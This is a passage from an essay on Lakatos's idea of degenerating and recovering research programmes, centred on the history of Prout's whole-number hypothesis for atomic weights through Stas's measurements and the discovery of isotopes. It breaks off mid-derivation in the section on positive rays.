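# Research programmes that recovered after apparent degeneration, from Prout's hypothesis to heliocentrism

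## What makes a research programme degenerate, and why recoveries matter

In the philosophy of science, a research programme is a series of theories that share a set of central claims and a plan for developing them. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, based his account of science on such programmes in the late 1960s. He called a programme progressive when its successive versions predict new facts, and degenerating when they only catch up with facts already known. He held that a degenerating programme may still recover. He and his followers drew on episodes in the history of physics and chemistry, including William Prout's 1815 hypothesis that atomic weights are whole-number multiples of the weight of hydrogen, Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy, the wave theory of light and the atomic theory of matter.

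These episodes matter because people can use them to argue against giving up on a research programme too soon. Anyone whose project has produced little for years, including researchers in AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act as intended), can argue that sun-centred astronomy once looked hopeless too. Whether this is a good defence depends on what happened in the old episodes and on what "degenerating" means.

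### Theories that were born refuted

Lakatos started from a difficulty in the work of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if its supporters can say beforehand which observation would refute it. On the simplest reading, a scientist must give up a theory that fails such a test.

History fits that rule badly. In the posthumous collection *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (1978), Lakatos pointed out that when Newton published his theory of gravitation, it was well known that it could not properly explain the moon's motion. The point at which Mercury passes closest to the sun also drifts slightly faster than the theory allows. Astronomers accepted this as a difficulty some eighty-five years before anyone counted it as a refutation, and by then Einstein had a theory that explained it. If Newton's followers had obeyed the rule, they would have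 dropped one of the most successful theories in physics as soon as it was published. Lakatos thought that good theories normally have known problems like these.

They could carry on without cheating because of how theories are tested. Newton's laws alone imply nothing about what an astronomer will see tonight. To make a prediction, the astronomer has to add assumptions about where the planets are, how heavy they are, how the atmosphere bends light, and whether any other force is at work. Call the laws H, the added assumptions A and the predicted observation O. If H and A are both true, O will occur. If O does not occur, at least one of H and A is false, but logic does not settle which to change.

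In an earlier paper, *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) separated refutation from rejection. A refutation shows that something in the body of science needs revising, but only a better theory gives anyone a reason to drop the theory under test. Kepler's elliptical orbits conflicted with Descartes's theory that whirlpools of fluid carried the planets round, but people rejected Descartes's theory only once Newton had provided a better one.

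Lakatos built on Popper's ideas as well as criticising them. He called the rule of dropping refuted theories "naive falsificationism" and granted that Popper also held a better view. Popper let scientists rescue a theory with a new assumption as long as it made the theory more testable, and he wrote that some dogmatism is useful, since without it nobody would find out how strong a theory is. Lakatos applied Popper's test for a permissible rescue to a whole series of theories.

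### The parts of a programme

In this account, every programme has a hard core of claims that its adherents decide not to give up when a test goes wrong. The hard core of Newton's programme was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. A protective belt of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core, and when a prediction fails, adherents change something in the belt. An anomaly is a result that conflicts with the current version of the programme, so its adherents regard it as something they have yet to explain.

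The third part is the positive heuristic, a plan for which models to build and which problems to attack next. Lakatos illustrated it with Newton's work. Newton began with a single point-like planet going round a fixed, point-like sun. That model broke his third law, under which the planet must also pull on the sun, so he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, turned the points into solid balls, set the balls spinning, and let the planets attract one another. No observation forced the early changes. Newton must have known that his first models were false, and he knew roughly what would replace them. In Lakatos's view, a scientist with a good plan can list anomalies and set them aside for years because he already expects the present version to fail and the plan supplies the next one.

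Allan (2016), in *Imre Lakatos*, a short critical essay, repeats the philosopher Alan Musgrave's objection that not all Newtonians decided to treat their core as irrefutable, since some suggested changing the law of gravitation itself. Allan also notes that a hard core can usually be identified only in hindsight, and that Lakatos gave no clear rules for doing it. A historian who picks the core after the event can pick whichever part survived, and then almost any abandoned idea will count as having recovered.

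### Progress, degeneration and ad hoc changes

Lakatos assessed series of theories in which each theory modifies the one before it to deal with some anomaly. He called a series theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some novel fact, meaning one that was unexpected, or even ruled out, on the earlier view. (His collaborator Elie Zahar later proposed a different test of novelty.) The series is empirically progressive if some of those predictions also come true. Lakatos called a series progressive if it meets both conditions, and degenerating otherwise.

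Lakatos illustrated the difference with an imaginary astronomer who uses Newton's theory to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet. When the planet strays from that path, the astronomer suggests that a second, unknown planet is pulling it off course and works out where that planet must be. The revised theory now makes a prediction that the old one did not, that a telescope pointed at a certain patch of sky will show a planet. This is theoretical progress, which anyone can check without making an observation. If a telescope then finds the planet, there is empirical progress as well, and the anomaly has become a success for Newton's theory.

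The same astronomer could go wrong in three ways, which match Lakatos's three kinds of ad hoc change.

Suppose the astronomer says only that "a disturbing influence" acts on p, equal to whatever gap there is between its calculated and observed paths. This removes the contradiction, but the theory makes no new predictions. Lakatos called such changes ad hoc₁.

Or suppose that the astronomer does predict a second planet, but the telescope shows nothing. The astronomer suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it, but a satellite sent to look for the cloud finds none. The astronomer then suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, but a second satellite finds no field. These suggestions are all bold and testable, but they all fail. They are ad hoc₂, meaning that they add new content but none of it is confirmed. Lakatos's historical example was Bohr, Kramers and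 Slater's 1924 theory of radiation, whose new predictions all failed.

The last kind is harder to spot. Suppose the astronomer fits a small repeating correction to p's past positions, tries the same correction on a neighbouring planet, and unexpectedly finds that it works there too. The correction has led to a novel fact, and observation has confirmed it. But the correction is a patch, because nothing in Newton's plan of looking for bodies and working out their attractions suggested it. Lakatos called this ad hoc₃, gave Max Planck's first radiation formula of 1900 as an example, and stated in a footnote that he counted a programme as degenerating even if it anticipates novel facts in this patched-up way.

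The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) mentions only two ways a programme can degenerate, by making no novel predictions or by making novel predictions that turn out false. These are safer tests for historical cases than whether a change follows from the programme's plan, because a failed or missing prediction is usually a matter of record, while the plan depends on the historian's interpretation.

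Three further features of the definition make it difficult to apply.

Lakatos required each new version of a programme to add content, but thought it enough for some of that content to be confirmed "every now and then". He did not say how long the gaps between confirmations may be, so a programme that has gone thirty years without a confirmed prediction might be degenerating, or it might be between successes.

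Lakatos observed that the same theories and evidence can form a progressive series or a degenerating one, depending on whether the theories or the evidence came first. If a stargazer had already noticed the second planet by chance, the astronomer who proposed it to explain p's path would only have been accommodating a known fact. Judging a programme therefore requires accurate dates.

A programme can also start to degenerate because a rival succeeds. Lakatos counted a programme as degenerating when it explains facts only after a rival has predicted and found them. The faster the rival finds new facts, the more the programme has to explain in this way.

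His own use of the planet story shows how much a verdict can depend on when one makes it. In his first telling, none of the three searches finds anything, and the story ends either with yet another hypothesis or forgotten in old journal volumes. By the definition just given, that is a degenerating series. About thirty pages later, he cited the same story as an example of theoretical progress, adding that every prediction in it is eventually verified after three apparent refutations. Both versions include the same failed searches, but the second follows the story further.

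### The argument for patience

This suggests a general argument, which has a simple form:

1. Some research programmes degenerated.
2. Some of these later recovered.
3. While they were degenerating, nobody could have known that they would recover.
4. So it would have been a mistake to abandon them early.

The first premise requires degeneration in the strict sense. A programme is not degenerate merely because it was unpopular or its critics could list many unsolved problems. Nor is dormancy enough, since a programme's theories may get no worse while few people work on it.

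For the second premise, recovery has to mean that the same programme returns to making novel predictions that are confirmed. If a later theory borrows a phrase or a picture from an older one but drops the older theory's hard core, it is doubtful that the old programme has recovered.

Lakatos defended the third premise. He wrote that one can be wise "only after the event", because there is no ascertainable limit to human ingenuity in devising new versions of a theory that predict more than the old ones, or to the luck those versions may have, even when the theory is false. But if nobody could have known that a past programme would recover, nobody can know that a present one will.

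The three premises, even if true, do not establish the conclusion. It also requires evidence that the people who stayed contributed to the recovery, since otherwise they could have left and come back later. Staying also has downsides, including the years that other people spent on programmes that never recovered. And a choice that turned out badly may still have been reasonable given what people knew at the time.

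What Lakatos himself concluded was weaker than line 4. He did not say that leaving a degenerating programme is a mistake. He said that staying can be rational, until a rival overtakes the programme and even afterwards, so long as those who stay admit how poor its record is. He compared it to playing a risky game, in which the irrational thing is to deceive oneself about the risk. The scores of both sides must be on public display at all times. He then took back a good part of the permission: journal editors should refuse the papers that adherents of a degenerating programme typically write, and research foundations should refuse them money. Adherents could for the most part carry on only in private. (Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend complained that, without a time limit, such standards give no guidance.)

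Lakatos wrote against continued funding for degenerating programmes, so anyone who cites him in support of it misrepresents him. He did allow that such decisions can be controversial and call for common sense.

### Three claims that people run together

Much of the appeal of the argument for patience comes from mixing three claims. Lakatos made all three, using different cases for each. The first is that a young programme deserves protection from established rivals. The second is that a programme with a great many anomalies may still be progressing. The third, which the argument depends on, is that a programme that really is degenerating may recover.

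Lakatos supported his case for sheltering new programmes with the example of the kinetic theory of heat, which explains heat as the motion of molecules. Its rival described how heat behaves without assuming anything about what matter consists of. For decades, Lakatos wrote, the kinetic theory seemed to lag behind, until in 1905 Albert Einstein and Marian Smoluchowski used it to explain Brownian motion, the constant jitter of tiny particles in a fluid. He concluded that scientists should not abandon a new programme if it would count as progressive had its rival not existed. A programme that has lagged for decades is hardly new, but the rule protects it only if it is still making progress and looks poor merely by comparison, not if it has stopped producing predictions.

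Lakatos used Newton and, at greater length, Prout as examples of progress amid anomalies. The heading of his section on Prout describes a programme "progressing in an ocean of anomalies". He wrote that there was never any rational reason to eliminate the programme, and that it produced a progressive shift despite considerable hitches. He had already used the "demise and subsequent resuscitation" of Prout's theory in the 1968 paper, borrowing the example from the philosopher Joseph Agassi. There he used it to argue against the idea that a well-tested falsification is final, and did not connect it to degeneration.

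The one exception is Lakatos's remark, shortly before he turned to Prout, that a programme in a degenerating phase can sometimes get moving again through a "creative shift" in its positive heuristic. In a footnote, he gives as examples the chemist Frederick Soddy's contribution to Prout's programme and the physicist Wolfgang Pauli's to Niels Bohr's theory of the atom. So within a few pages, Lakatos describes Prout's programme as progressing in a heading and implies in a footnote that it came out of degeneration. Both can be true if the programme degenerated for a time during a longer advance. Lakatos did not say when that period began or which changes during it were ad hoc.

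To support the claim that degenerating programmes come back, he also discussed the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. He called Albert Michelson's long series of experiments testing versions of it, from 1881 to 1935, a fascinating example of degeneration. He immediately added that programmes may climb out of such troughs and that the ether might still return. Because he described only a possible return, the ether is not an example of a programme that recovered.

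He described the degeneration of Bohr's programme in more detail than any other. By the mid-1920s its adherents were repairing formulas to fit the data. When Bohr's formula for the spectra of two-atom molecules failed, they replaced the term m² with m(m+1), which fitted the data but did nothing else. Alfred Landé introduced a special rule in 1924 to explain certain paired lines in the spectra of metals such as sodium. A year later Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck proposed that the electron spins, although in their model its surface would have had to move faster than light. Meanwhile Louis de Broglie had started a rival programme, wave mechanics, which explained Bohr's rules, led to the discovery of a new fact and soon replaced Bohr's programme altogether. Pauli's contribution may have revived Bohr's programme earlier, as the footnote implies, but it did not recover from its later decline.

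Of the three claims, the argument for patience depends on the one with the least support in Lakatos's own writing, which offers only a footnote, a hope about the ether, and some general remarks about comebacks. The claim may still be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as central to his view the idea that a programme can lose its scientific standing and later regain it, so critics can say only that a programme looks unhealthy at present. But whether and how often this has happened is a historical question.

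### The questions to put to each case

We have to judge from the actual history whether it was wise to be patient with a programme. Lakatos preferred what he called rational reconstruction, in which the historian tells the story as it would have gone had scientists followed Lakatos's standards and puts the deviations in footnotes. He argued, for example, that a historian should include electron spin in Bohr's programme of 1913 because it fits the plan, although Bohr may not even have thought of it at the time. He also wrote that "the Proutian programme is not Prout's programme". Such a reconstruction may be a fair way to display the logic of an idea, but the people who had to decide whether to stay with the programme did not have the improved version.

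Three questions then settle what a case is worth as evidence for patience.

To decide whether a programme was degenerating by Lakatos's definition, one has to find out what its successive versions predicted, which predictions came true, and whether the predicted facts were already known. The programme may instead have been dormant, progressing despite its anomalies, or advancing more slowly than a rival.

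A programme may have recovered because its adherents reached a better version of the theory by following its plan, or because they changed the plan. Someone may have built an instrument or worked out the mathematics that earlier workers lacked. People working on something else may also have made the decisive discovery.

Judging whether adherents' persistence contributed to a programme's recovery means estimating what would have happened had they all given up. Historians cannot establish this with certainty from archives, but they can look for evidence that those who revived the programme used its adherents' measurements and methods, had learned from them, or took up a problem that would otherwise have been forgotten. If a discovery made elsewhere would have revived the idea at the same date anyway, the adherents' persistence made no difference to the recovery, even though they were right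 about nature.

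## Prout's hypothesis and the difference between anomaly and degeneration

Chemists had evidence against Prout's hypothesis from the year he published it, and they kept finding more for the rest of the century. Whether these anomalies meant the hypothesis was degenerating depends on how its supporters changed it in response, and on whether any new predictions from those changes came true.

### How chemists obtained atomic weights

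Nobody in the nineteenth century could weigh a single atom. Chemists weighed the substances that went into a compound and worked out how heavy one kind of atom was compared with another. If 8 grams of oxygen combine with 1 gram of hydrogen to make water, and water contains one atom of each, an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom. If water contains two atoms of hydrogen, the answer is 16. Holden, in a history of atomic weights for the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, calls this a catch-22, since a chemist needed the weights to find the formula and the formula to find the weights. John Dalton, who founded the chemical atomic theory, assumed that if two elements form only one known compound, it contains one atom of each. Chemists argued about formulas for decades, but a wrong formula usually just doubled or halved a weight, which left most whole numbers whole.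 (It did turn lead's 207 into 103.5.)

Many elements do not combine conveniently with hydrogen, so chemists calculated their atomic weights through chains of reactions. The Belgian chemist Jean Stas published one such set of measurements in 1860. When he removed the oxygen from 100 grams of potassium chlorate, 60.846 grams of potassium chloride remained, so 39.154 grams had been oxygen. Potassium chlorate contains three oxygen atoms with an atomic weight of 16 each, or 48 in total, which makes potassium chloride 74.59. He also found that 100 grams of silver reacts with 69.103 grams of potassium chloride, so silver must be 107.94. The same amount of silver combines with 32.8445 grams of chlorine, which makes chlorine 35.45 and leaves 39.14 for potassium. An error in the first step would affect every weight calculated after it.

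### Prout's two claims

William Prout, an English physician with an interest in chemistry, published his idea anonymously in 1815 and added a correction in 1816. *Prime Matter*, an annotated edition of the two papers, follows the historian William Brock in separating two hypotheses. The multiples hypothesis is that every atomic weight is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. The protyle hypothesis, named after the Greek for "first matter", is that the elements are made of hydrogen. If atoms are clusters of hydrogen and weights simply add up, the multiples hypothesis follows. But if the weights turn out not to be multiples, someone can still believe in a common matter by making the building block smaller than hydrogen or by denying that the weights add up, and Prout's successors tried both.

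Prout's evidence was a set of tables comparing his own figures with other people's. With hydrogen as 1, he gave chlorine as 36, compared with 35.3 from the analyses of the Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius. He gave potassium as 40, against Berzelius's 39.3, and nickel as 28, against 29.2. Prout printed the other values to show how close they were to his.

He could find whole numbers because his data were imprecise enough to allow them. As *Prime Matter* points out, he took his value for calcium from an analysis that gave a figure near 20 and did not use another that gave about 20.3. His own experiments on phosphorus disagreed by twice the weight of a hydrogen atom. An error of one per cent in a single weighing would have moved potassium from 40 to 39. With errors of that size, the measurements could neither support nor refute the multiples hypothesis.

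In *Researches on the Mutual Relations of Atomic Weights*, Stas wrote that the hypothesis had allowed Prout to divine the density of hydrogen forty years before anyone measured it accurately. Prout did get a good value, 0.0694 of the density of air, when the accepted figure was 0.073. But he calculated it from the density of ammonia, a heavier gas that is easier to weigh and that contains three volumes of hydrogen to one of nitrogen. He then derived the whole numbers from this new density and used it as evidence for them, so the hypothesis had not predicted it.

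### From Berzelius to Stas

In 1825 the Glasgow chemist Thomas Thomson published a book containing a large set of analyses that supported Prout almost perfectly, and according to Stas, nearly everyone in England accepted the hypothesis as a result. Berzelius wrote that the kindest thing Thomson's contemporaries could do was forget that the book had ever appeared. Thomson's defence, quoted in *Nineteenth-Century Speculations on the Complexity of the Chemical Elements* (Farrar, 1965), did not help. He said he had assumed that chemists would think him capable of doing the analysis properly, whatever procedure his book described. Edward Turner in 1833 and Frederick Penny in 1839 did fresh analyses and found that the hypothesis was not exact.

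The hypothesis then had its best few years. Berzelius had put carbon's atomic weight at about 12.2. In 1839–40 the French chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas, working with Stas, burned carbon, weighed the gas it produced and got 12. In 1843 Dumas made water from its elements and found exactly 8 parts of oxygen to 1 of hydrogen by weight, as Prout's hypothesis required, and two German chemists confirmed the result. These are the strongest candidates for confirmed novel predictions in the record. Prout's figure for carbon contradicted that of Berzelius, the leading authority, and better work confirmed it.

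The result for water did not last. Vincent (1902), in *On a general numerical connexion between the atomic weights*, used values of 15.88 for oxygen and 11.9 for carbon, with hydrogen as 1. Carbon and oxygen were still very nearly in the ratio 12 to 16, but neither was a whole-number multiple of hydrogen.

Chlorine had been a problem for Prout's hypothesis all along. In 1842–43 Jean Charles de Marignac, a chemist in Geneva, measured its atomic weight at 35.46, nearly halfway between two whole numbers.

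Stas set out to settle the matter, and wrote that he had begun with "an almost absolute confidence" in Prout's principle. For his 1860 memoir he chose seven elements, partly because chemists generally thought these elements obeyed the law, and measured twelve ratios between them and their compounds, several times each. The table below shows four of the twelve. The predicted figures already allow chlorine an atomic weight of 35.5, and the last column gives the difference between Stas's average and Prout's figure, divided by the range of Stas's results.

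| Combines or reacts with 100 parts of silver | Stas's lowest and highest results | Figure from Prout's hypothesis | Distance ÷ range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 32.841–32.850 | 32.870 | 3 |
| Sulphur | 14.849–14.854 | 14.814 | 8 |
| Sodium chloride | 54.206–54.209 | 54.166 | 14 |
| Potassium chloride | 69.099–69.107 | 68.981 | 15 |

In all twelve series, Prout's figure fell outside the range of Stas's measurements, by two to fifteen times the width of that range. Marignac, reviewing the work, put the gap at six to eight times the range, and thirteen or fourteen in two cases, but his own table of the results shows slightly more variation. Stas concluded that the law was "a pure illusion" and that the elements were distinct substances with no simple relation between their weights. He also noticed that ammonium, which is nitrogen plus four hydrogens, weighed 4.02 more than nitrogen instead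 of 4, and he suspected that the accepted weight of hydrogen was wrong.

### Units of a half and a quarter

Marignac had accounted for chlorine's atomic weight of 35.5 by proposing that the true unit was half the weight of a hydrogen atom. In 1857 Dumas went further and allowed some elements to have atomic weights that were multiples of a quarter of hydrogen's.

These changes gave up predictions and added none. The original hypothesis ruled out an atomic weight of 35.5, and the new version allowed it along with every weight the original had allowed. The changes also gave up half of Prout's hypothesis, because hydrogen cannot be the matter of which everything else is made if the unit is smaller than a hydrogen atom.

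Marignac calculated that Stas's atomic weights missed the nearest whole or half unit by 0.056 on average. Random numbers would miss by 0.125, so the half unit fits noticeably better than chance. But random numbers would miss the nearest quarter unit by only 0.0625 on average, and Stas's weights miss it by about as much. By 1860, then, Dumas's rule, which allowed quarter units, fitted the best measurements hardly better than it would have fitted random numbers.

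Marignac repeated a more general defence, that the unity of matter does not depend on the size of the unit, which could be a hundredth or a thousandth of a hydrogen atom. That is true, but with a unit so small, no chemist's weighings could have counted against the idea. The defence is ad hoc₁ in Lakatos's classification because it predicts nothing new.

### Suspected impurity and variable composition

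In his 1860 reply to Stas, Marignac accepted that the experiments were exact, but pointed out that repeating one method measures only its consistency. If silver nitrate always holds slightly more nitric acid than its formula allows, even the most careful analysis will give the same wrong answer every time. He knew that concentrated sulphuric acid departs from its formula in this way. When warmed, it loses vapour until it contains about one per cent of extra water, and then its composition stays constant. Marignac also noted that Stas's two independent methods gave different atomic weights for silver, 107.943 and 107.924, and that Marignac's own analyses of different silver salts had given 107.968.

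This rescue added testable content, because it implied that some well-known compounds do not contain their elements in exactly fixed proportions and that quite different methods would give different weights. After Stas published further work in 1865, Farrar reports, Marignac had to admit that variable composition was not significant in the compounds Stas had used. The prediction was new but it failed, which is what Lakatos meant by ad hoc₂.

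A simpler version of the idea blamed ordinary impurity, in which case better purification should have brought the measured weights closer to Prout's. Marignac compared his own results from the 1840s with those from Stas's far more careful work. Silver had gone from 107.921 to 107.943 and chlorine from 35.456 to 35.46, both slightly towards Prout's figures. Potassium had gone from 39.115 to 39.13 and nitrogen from 14.02 to 14.04, both slightly away. Marignac concluded that Stas's extra care had brought the results no nearer to the law overall, and he expected the same of future improvements.

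He still thought the atomic weights were too close to whole numbers for this to be an accident. He compared Prout's law to the gas laws, which hold only approximately because of disturbing influences that someone might later calculate. He suggested that whatever binds the primordial matter into atoms might also change its weight, so that the whole weighs slightly more or less than the sum of its parts. He said he attached no importance to this except as an illustration. He did not say how large the change should be for any element, so nobody could test the idea in 1860.

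### Crookes's averages

In 1886 the English chemist William Crookes questioned the assumption, shared by nearly everyone, that all atoms of an element weigh the same. He told the British Association that calcium's atomic weight of 40 might mean that most calcium atoms weigh 40, some weigh 39 or 41, and a few weigh 38 or 42. A fractional atomic weight would then be an average of whole-number weights.

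Aston (1922), in *Isotopes*, asked why chemists had not taken up this alternative much earlier. Faced with fractional weights, they could keep either Prout's whole numbers or Dalton's identical atoms, and they chose Dalton's atoms. Aston thought this choice "as wise in principle as it was wrong in fact", because identical atoms gave chemists something definite to work with, and they could do little with a mixture of atoms that behave identically. There also seemed to be direct evidence against the mixture, since nobody had separated heavier hydrogen molecules from lighter ones, which the physicist James Clerk Maxwell argued would be possible if both existed. Aston considered such arguments lamentably weak, because separating atoms that differ by even ten per cent in weight turned out to be extremely difficult.

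Crookes tried to separate an element into lighter and heavier parts. He dissolved yttria, an earth then thought to contain a single element, and repeatedly precipitated it in fractions. The fractions glowed with different spectra although their chemistry was almost the same, and he called their components "meta-elements". If he was right, repeated fractionation should divide other elements too. But as methods improved, chemists separated the rare earths into ordinary elements, each with its own spectrum and a definite weight, and found that Crookes had been studying a mixture of these. They abandoned the meta-elements, and the fractional atomic weights remained unexplained.

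Crookes's proposal was the boldest attempt to rescue Prout's hypothesis, and the only one to offer a workable explanation of fractional weights while keeping the units whole. In 1900, none of its added content had been confirmed. Yet it was close to the truth, since many elements are mixtures of isotopes, atoms with the same chemistry and different weights. The definition of ad hoc₂ does not distinguish between wrong and nearly right ideas when their predictions fail.

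### Strutt's calculation

By the end of the nineteenth century, atomic weights were known accurately enough to estimate the probability that their closeness to whole numbers was an accident. Strutt (1901), in *On the tendency of the atomic weights to approximate to whole numbers*, concluded that this probability was no more than about one in a thousand.

Stas's seven elements can illustrate such a calculation. If atomic weights could fall anywhere, the distance from each to the nearest whole number would be equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.5. The average distance would be 0.25, and the total for seven elements would be about 1.75. On the scale where oxygen is 16, Stas's values differ from the nearest whole number by 0.057 for silver, 0.46 for chlorine, 0.13 for potassium, 0.05 for sodium, 0.04 for nitrogen, 0.074 for sulphur and 0.094 for lead. These differences add up to 0.905,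 about half the total expected by chance.

To find the probability of a total this small, divide it by 0.5, which gives x = 1.81, and calculate

P = [x⁷ − 7(x − 1)⁷] / 7!

The first term counts all the combinations of seven misses that add up to no more than x, and the second removes those in which one miss is bigger than 0.5. The resulting probability is 0.012, or about one in 80. Including carbon at 12.00 lowers it to about one in 350, and a few more elements with weights close to whole numbers would lower it to less than one in a thousand.

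The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on which elements are included. Stas had picked his partly because people thought they obeyed Prout's law, so a calculation based on them will somewhat overstate the evidence. The choice of scale matters even more. With hydrogen as 1, the weights in the list Vincent used differ from whole numbers by a total of 1.19 for the same seven elements, and the probability rises to about one in 14. The weights clustered strongly around whole numbers when chemists measured them against a sixteenth of an oxygen atom, but much less so when they used hydrogen, the unit in Prout's hypothesis.

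Ruling out coincidence does not explain why chlorine's atomic weight is almost midway between two whole numbers, or why potassium's is 0.13 away from one when Stas's measurements were far more precise than that. Strutt's result showed that the weights had some common cause, but not that it was the one Prout had proposed.

### How Lakatos retold the story

In his main text, Lakatos wrote that Prout knew very well that anomalies abounded and blamed them on impure samples. He retracted this in a footnote: "Alas, all this is rational reconstruction rather than actual history." According to the footnote, Prout denied that there were any anomalies and claimed that chlorine was exactly 36. Prout came closest to the view in the main text when he remarked that gases still contain water however well one dries them, and that his hypothesis would show how much.

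The rest of Lakatos's account is also more favourable to Prout's supporters than the historical record. He described them as overthrowing the accepted theories of purification one after another, but gave no example of a theory they overthrew. He also called their fight against unfavourable evidence "a series of successful appeals". The appeal did succeed for carbon, and for a time it seemed to succeed for water. But for chlorine, potassium and nitrogen, two decades of better chemistry left the disagreement unchanged. Lakatos quoted Marignac as encouraged by the progress, although Marignac predicted in the same reply that no closer agreement would come.

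Lakatos was also unfair to Stas. He described Stas as giving up in frustration over some stubborn instances, and added in a footnote that setbacks inevitably make many scientists abandon a programme, so historians need "mob-psychology". Stas had started as a believer, spent years on the problem, and changed his mind because of measurements that were better than anyone else's, with little influence from other scientists.

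Lakatos's treatment of Crookes matters most for the question of degeneration. He wrote that Crookes's new theories, which could not anticipate any new fact, "were eliminated from the (rationally reconstructed) history of science". But by his own definition, failed theories like these are what make a series degenerating. A historian who leaves them out will find that almost any programme that eventually succeeded was progressive throughout.

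Thomas Kuhn complained in 1971 that what Lakatos called history was philosophy with made-up examples. The complaint is fair in the case of Prout, where Lakatos's logical analysis is much better than his history. Lakatos pointed out that "atomic weights are whole numbers" and "chlorine weighs 35.5" contradict each other only if chlorine is a single pure element, and that chemists believed this because they wrongly assumed that chemical purification leaves only one kind of atom. Marignac had looked for the fault in the compounds and the weighing, and even Crookes, who questioned the assumption, relied on chemical methods to separate the different atoms.

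### Was the programme degenerating by 1900?

The case for saying yes is that after the early 1840s nothing that Prout's supporters added to the hypothesis came true. The half and quarter units made it weaker. Variable composition and the meta-elements made new predictions, which failed. Of the two successes, one had been reversed, and hydrogen no longer served as the common measure. Meanwhile people went on hunting for patterns in the numbers. *Isotopes and Atomic Weights*, a later lecture by Aston, quotes the chemist William Ramsay in 1897 on the "almost innumerable attempts" to find a formula that would reproduce the weights. Vincent described one formula, by Edmund Mills, which allowed its inventor to choose a new whole number for every element. With that much freedom, he observed, the calculated weights could be made to match the measured ones as closely as anyone liked. (He then proposed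 a formula of his own and inserted gaps in the list of elements to make it fit.)

On the other hand, Farrar shows that the belief in a common matter stayed active and attracted many of the leading chemists of the century. The evidence for some pattern also improved over time. Clarke, who recalculated the atomic weights from all the published data for the Smithsonian Institution in 1882, wrote that he had started with a strong prejudice against Prout's hypothesis but that the facts had forced him to consider it respectfully. The pattern could be called a confirmed prediction. If there is any truth in Prout's idea, weights that nobody had measured well in 1815 should turn out close to whole numbers, and more of them did than chance would allow. Dalton's identical, indivisible atoms gave no reason to expect that. The hypothesis also prompted useful work. Lord Rayleigh began weighing nitrogen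 as another test of it, which led to the discovery of argon and the other inert gases.

These points are weaker than they look. Prout had started from the closeness of atomic weights to whole numbers, so finding more of it extended a known regularity, and no version of the hypothesis could predict which elements would be exceptions or by how much. The hypothesis prompted the discovery of argon but did not predict it. There may not even have been a single programme. Prout, Dumas, Marignac and Crookes shared a hunch that the elements have a common origin, but their series of theories barely meets Lakatos's description of a programme because they had no common plan for what to try next.

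If Prout's hypothesis counts as a research programme, it was degenerating from the mid-1840s until at least 1900. The lack of confirmed predictions justifies this verdict, not the number of anomalies. Chlorine was just as much of an anomaly in 1815, when the hypothesis was new, and carbon was an anomaly until Dumas and Stas turned it into a success.

This verdict is compatible with Lakatos's claim that there was never a rational reason to eliminate the programme, because in 1900 no better theory explained why the weights clustered. But it contradicts his heading, which describes the programme as "progressing in an ocean of anomalies". Strutt's 1901 paper gave readers good grounds for thinking that there was some truth in Prout's idea. But chemists had been trying to find out what that truth was for sixty years, and nothing in their attempts suggested that the answer would come from outside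 chemistry.

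## Isotopes and what survived of Prout's hypothesis

Between 1906 and 1920, researchers studying either the products of radioactive decay or electrical discharges in low-pressure gases found that many elements are mixtures of atoms with different weights. They were not trying to test Prout's hypothesis, but their finding explained chlorine's atomic weight of 35.46. The hypothesis was still false.

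### Elements that chemists could not separate

In 1906 Bertram Boltwood, a chemist at Yale, discovered a radioactive substance that he called ionium. Once its salts were mixed with those of thorium, he could find no chemical process that would separate them. Two chemists in Berlin worked on the problem for years, and so did Carl Auer von Welsbach, an expert on the rare earths. As Aston pointed out, radioactivity allowed them to detect far smaller changes in a mixture than Crookes could when he was fractionating yttria, but they found no change.

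If the parts of a substance react identically, a chemist normally has no reason to suspect it is a mixture. But ionium and thorium decay at very different rates, so these chemists knew they had two substances before they tried to separate them. In a 1913 review, reprinted in the annotated collection *Elements and Atoms*, Soddy counted more than forty radioactive substances that chemical analysis alone would have sorted into ten elements.

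Soddy, Kasimir Fajans and others worked out the rule behind this. An atom that emits an alpha particle becomes 4 units lighter and moves back two places in the periodic table. An atom that emits a beta particle, which is an electron, loses almost no weight and moves forward one place. An atom that emits one alpha particle and two beta particles therefore returns to its original place but is 4 units lighter, as when uranium of weight 238 turns into uranium of weight 234. Soddy called atoms that share a place isotopes, from the Greek for "same place".

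Ernest Rutherford's 1911 theory of the atom suggested how atoms with the same chemistry could differ in weight. If an atom has a small, heavy nucleus with electrons around it, its chemistry depends on the electric charge of the nucleus, and two nuclei can have the same charge but different weights. Soddy later said that isotopes have "identical outsides but different insides".

As early as 1910, Soddy saw that ordinary elements might also be mixtures, in which case their atomic weights need not form a simple pattern. Unlike Crookes, he could point to real examples.

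Chemists could also test Soddy's theory by comparing the atomic weights of lead from different minerals. Radium, with an atomic weight of 226, emits five alpha particles as it decays to lead, which should leave lead of weight 206. Thorium, at 232, emits six, which should leave lead of 208. Ordinary lead has an atomic weight of 207.2. In 1913 Soddy suggested that lead from uranium minerals would be lighter than this and lead from thorium minerals heavier. Theodore Richards at Harvard, a leading authority on atomic weights, measured 206.08 for lead from a Norwegian uranium mineral. Otto Hönigschmid in Vienna measured 207.9 for lead from a thorium mineral. These were novel facts in Lakatos's strictest sense, because chemists had believed that an element has the same atomic weight wherever it comes from.

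### Two kinds of neon

Lead could have been a special case, since radioactive decay produces some of it. The first evidence of isotopes in an element that has nothing to do with radioactivity came from J. J. Thomson, the discoverer of the electron, who ran the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. He was studying positive rays, which are beams of atoms or molecules that have lost electrons in a discharge tube. He passed a narrow beam through an electric field, which pushed the atoms sideways, and a magnetic field, which pushed them up or down. For an atom of charge e, mass m and speed v, the two deflections are

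x = aEe / mv² and y = bBe / mv

where E and B are the strengths of the fields, and a and b depend on the apparatus. The atoms in a beam have many different speeds, but the speed cancels out if the second deflection is squared and divided by the first:

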